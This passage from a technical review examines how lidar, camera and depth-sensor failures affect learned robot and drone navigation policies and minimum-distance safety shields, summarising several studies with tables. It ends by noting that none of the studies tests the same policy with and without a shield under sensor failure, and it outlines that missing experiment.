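As false short readings became more frequent, the fused controller's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than the predictive controller's. Most of the predictive controller's failures were timeouts or unsafe proximity, defined as less than 0.35 m of clearance ahead for three control steps in a row (a tenth of a second). Elgouhary and El-Wakeel explain that false readings made open paths look blocked. The delay and the repeated scans then kept the false obstacles in the data for several more steps.

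This test gives little evidence about the effect of the minimum-clearance stop, because the team made no runs without it. The sensor failure does reach the rule, since the program that applies the stop receives the damaged scan. The team acknowledge that the study doesn't separate the effect of the stop from the effects of smoothing α and using the network only near another car. The fused controller may have done better because of any of these, or because its network uses a few summary figures while the predictive controller checks individual beams.

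Whether a false reading stops the car depends on how the monitor calculates clearance. If it uses the shortest beam, a single false reading of 0.10 m can stop the car. If it uses a low percentile of the beams, that percentile must be above the 12th to exclude the false readings, because 12% of the forward beams are false in each affected scan. Repeated scans may instead prevent a necessary stop if the monitor's check for old data accepts them as new.

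The team varied the rate of false short readings, which are the less dangerous kind of error for a distance rule because they mostly cause needless stops. The team did not remove the other car from the scan. The delay and repeated scans could cause late braking, but they were the same at all three rates, so comparing the rates can't show their effect.

### A lidar inside a learned network

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, switched off a simulated robot's cameras and measured how much a lidar could make up for the loss. The robot's policy is a recurrent network, which carries activity over from one step to the next, and its connections follow the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. The lidar has 32 rays and a range of 8 m. The software converts each distance r to 1 − r/8, which is 0 for open space and 1 for contact, and feeds the result into 37 neurons that sense head-bristle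 vibrations in the fly.

The lidar influences the robot's speed and heading through a learned path, and no distance threshold blocks a command. The assignment of rays to neurons is fixed, but training determines how the network uses the signals. Even when a ray reads 0.1 m, its effect on the speed and heading depends on the trained connections.

The robot had 12 s to reach a goal in a 14 m square arena with 20 obstacles. Each condition used the same 500 random layouts. The table gives the success rate and average collisions per run. The last column gives results for a version of the network that the team retrained without a lidar.

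| Cameras | Lidar on | Lidar off | Retrained without lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 96.6% / 2.3 | 83.8% / 19.3 | 95.2% / 2.0 |
| Left off | 73.4% / 26.7 | 55.0% / 67.6 | 83.4% / 4.8 |
| Right off | 91.6% / 4.9 | 74.4% / 32.3 | 81.0% / 6.7 |
| Both off | 64.6% / 40.1 | 45.2% / 80.5 | 53.4% / 13.9 |

With both cameras off, the lidar raised the success rate from 45.2% to 64.6% and halved the collisions. The program recorded an average of 80 collisions in 12 s, so it seems to count one long push against an obstacle as many collisions.

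The comparison overstates the lidar's importance, because the network always had lidar input during training and learned to depend on it. Switching the lidar off may also give the network false input. If the software sets a disabled lidar's readings to zero, as it does with a disabled camera's, the network receives the same signal as it would in an empty arena.

The retrained network is a fairer comparison. With both cameras off, the robot with a lidar had a success rate 11 percentage points higher than this network's, but almost three times as many collisions. Some of the difference in collisions may come from robots that stood still, because a stalled robot can avoid contact, as Mahzarnia and Jamshidi point out. The two networks also had different amounts of training. Even so, the halved collision count doesn't show that adding a lidar makes a robot safer when its cameras are off.

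A second sensor can also make a learned policy worse. The team replaced the arena's checkerboard pattern with realistic textures absent from training. Switching the lidar on then lowered the success rate of a control network, similar in size but with a different wiring pattern, from 26.8% to 7.4%. The lidar distances were still exact, so a distance rule using them would have worked as before.

The timing of a failure also affects how often the robot reaches its goal. When both cameras failed at the start, the fly network with its lidar reached the goal in 65.2% of runs, compared with 87.6% when they failed after six seconds. When the cameras were off for half of every four-second cycle, the rate was 89.6%. A robot will look more robust in a test that starts the failure late, or lets the sensor recover, than in one that removes the sensor for the whole run.

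The lidar was either off or delivering 50 scans a second without noise or delay. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi leave more realistic scans to later work.

### Noisy depth and a median filter

Tan and Lam (2026), in *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters*, corrupted the distances that a partly geometric navigator depends on. An ordinary program turns the depth image into a map of obstacles seen from above. Small networks choose a nearby target and propose paths to it. A formula then selects the path with the lowest average obstacle cost, where the cost at each point is

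e^(−d/λ),

with d the distance to the nearest obstacle and λ a constant. The formula favours clearance but sets no minimum, so it is a soft constraint. It uses the map made from the corrupted depth image, so the failure reaches it.

The team first added noise modelled on a common depth camera. In the most cluttered simulated rooms, their navigator's success rate hardly changed (84.8% without the noise and 86.3% with it). The rate for ViPlanner, a learned planner, fell from 60.6% to 17.1%.

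They then tried stronger errors in 101 episodes and compared their navigator with NavDP, the learned system with the fixed 0.5 m margin. The table gives each system's success rate as a percentage of its own rate with clean data. The depth noise grows with the square of the distance z, and the table gives its standard deviation in metres.

| Corruption | Tan and Lam's navigator | NavDP |
|---|---|---|
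| Depth noise of 0.02z² | 100 | 95 |
| Depth noise of 0.05z² | 19 | 92 |
| Depth noise of 0.05z², then a median filter | 100 | 92 |
| 10% of depth readings missing | 100 | 95 |
| 30% of depth readings missing | 91 | 61 |

At a noise level of 0.05z², where z is the distance in metres, readings of a wall 2 m away have a standard deviation of 20 cm. Tan and Lam attribute the failure to the map calculation, which probably marked many of the scattered readings as obstacles in open space. NavDP has no explicit map calculation, and its performance fell only a little.

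The median filter replaces each depth value with the middle value in a 3 × 3 block of pixels. On a flat surface with independent, normally distributed errors, this reduces the standard deviation to about 0.41 times its original size. Noise of 0.05z² therefore drops to about 0.02z², which the navigator had already tolerated without any loss.

The repair was easy because the errors were random and differed from pixel to pixel. If a dirty lens hides a whole box, the neighbouring pixels are wrong too, so taking their median doesn't help. The filter also removes anything that covers fewer than five of the nine pixels. A distant table leg one pixel wide covers only three, so the filter would turn it into background.

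Tan and Lam report success rates for these tests but don't report collisions. A robot that stopped for obstacles that weren't there would get the same score as one that drove into walls, so the drop to 19% doesn't show whether the noise made the robot dangerous or only ineffective.

### Training the policy on failures

A designer can also train the policy to handle failures instead of relying on a rule. In *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with half the obstacles and pits missing from its map. Besides the map, the policy receives the robot's acceleration and the forces in its joints, which change when a leg or the body hits something. The robot learned to back away after touching an unseen obstacle, step sideways and try again.

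The team compared this policy with one trained on complete maps and with a conventional planner. The table gives success rates, followed by collision scores. The collision score increases by one for each 0.1 s that the robot's body touches an obstacle.

| Obstacles on the map | Trained with half missing | Trained with none missing | Conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7% / 0 | 93.3% / 1.4 | 100% / 0.2 |
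| Half | 92.0% / 1.9 | 54.0% / 32.1 | 61% / 23.8 |
| None | 84.0% / 4.6 | 33.3% / 48.3 | 53% / 24.9 |

When the map showed no obstacles, training on failures raised success by about 50 percentage points and reduced contact by 90%. It did not measurably reduce performance when the map was complete. In a laboratory, the real robot also found its way around obstacles without a map of them, while the planner got stuck in front of each one.

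The robot's body in effect acts as an independent sensor. It detects a glass door that every camera and lidar has missed, but only by hitting it, which is what a minimum-distance rule is meant to prevent. Detecting obstacles by contact may be acceptable for a slow robot among walls and boxes, but not for one that moves among people.

Training also prepares a policy only for the kinds of failure it includes. Jin and colleagues found that their policy could not handle kinds of map noise that were absent from training. It always avoided obstacles shown on the map, so a false one could keep it from reaching its goal. A minimum-distance rule has the same weakness, and neither method can recognize a false obstacle without further information.

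Both 2026 studies with learned policies used milder versions of this training. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel randomly hid the other car's position from their network so that it would learn to work with lidar alone. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi randomly removed camera and lidar data while training two conventional image networks. With both cameras off and the lidar on, these networks reached the goal in 44.6% and 56.6% of runs, fewer than the fly network, which had no such training. The networks also differ in structure, though, so the training may still have helped. A clear test would train the same network with and without failures, as Jin and colleagues did.

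### Crashes in the shield's blind spots

A camera's limited view can affect the shield like an unplanned sensor failure. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone that flew 36 missions with and without a shield. The shield reduced crashes from 27 to 11. Ten of the 11 remaining crashes were collisions with obstacles, and in eight the obstacle was behind or beside the drone, where the camera could not detect it.

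In ten of the 11 crashes, the shield was flying its own fallback manoeuvre, such as backing away, and this had moved the drone out of the space it could measure. A revised shield backed away at 0.3 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s and checked this movement against its barrier condition. There were nine crashes with the revised shield, but a difference of two in 36 missions could easily be chance.

The search-and-rescue robot in *PA-SaR* had a similar gap, because its backup controller's commands did not have to meet the shield's limit for vulnerable terrain. Partly for this reason, the shield greatly reduced but did not eliminate the measured harm in 250 simulated missions. In a sensor-failure test, the backup controller may have no better information about its surroundings than the policy it replaces. The results should therefore record whether the policy or the shield was in control before each collision.

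### Few tests isolate the rule

Some rules need no obstacle sensor. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, trained a network to move a simulated robot to a goal while an obstacle crossed its path. In tests, the robot collided only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, so the team capped the goal distance given to the network at half an inch less than this. In 100,000 new runs, the collision rate fell from 5.47% to 0.007% and the success rate rose from 90.35% to 95.19%. The success rate rose because the network waited for the obstacle to pass and then often moved beyond the capped goal.

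A failed obstacle sensor can't disable this cap, but the network still needs the obstacle's position to time its movements. O'Brien and colleagues added slight noise to the network's inputs and never varied it, so the result doesn't show whether the cap would help a robot whose obstacle sensor had failed.

The table classifies the studies by the three parts of the comparison.

| Study | Failure added | Does bad data reach the rule? | Runs without the rule? |
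|---|---|---|---|
| Ganiuly and colleagues | missing, phantom and displaced vehicles | yes | no |
| Elgouhary and El-Wakeel | noise, delay, repeated scans, false short readings | yes | no |
| Mahzarnia and Jamshidi | cameras off | no rule | all |
| Tan and Lam | noisy or missing depth | soft constraint only | no |
| Jin and colleagues | invisible obstacles and pits | no rule | all |
| O'Brien and colleagues | none beyond fixed noise | no, the cap uses no obstacle data | yes |
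| *Aero-VPA* | none, but the camera has blind spots | yes | yes |
| *PA-SaR* | none beyond imperfect perception | yes | yes |
| Nukapotula and colleagues | none | no, the rule has exact distances | yes |
| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | none | it would, through shared detections and radar | yes |
| Scarbro and colleagues | none beyond the network's ordinary errors | yes | compared with another shield |

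None of the studies compares the same learned policy with and without a shield while a sensor failure affects both versions. The studies that switch a rule on and off do not make sensors fail, and those that deliberately fail a sensor either keep the rule on throughout or have no hard rule. The closest case on a real robot was the accidental tracking failure in Corsi, Kim and Fox's trials, but it did not affect the distances the rule used.

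The missing experiment would not be difficult to run, because Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's software publishes the damaged scan separately from the original. An experimenter could therefore choose which scan the policy receives and which the shield receives. Five set-ups would cover the comparison: two without the shield, one using the original scan and one the damaged scan, and three with the shield. Each would need more than the original study's 30 runs, because a collision rate near 50% measured over 30 runs has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

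A designer can predict without an experiment what will happen when a stationary box is missing from every scan. Experiments are needed for partial failures, such as a box that appears in two scans out of five or a person whose reported position is 200 ms old, because the result depends on how the policy, the shield and the brakes work together and is hard to calculate in advance.
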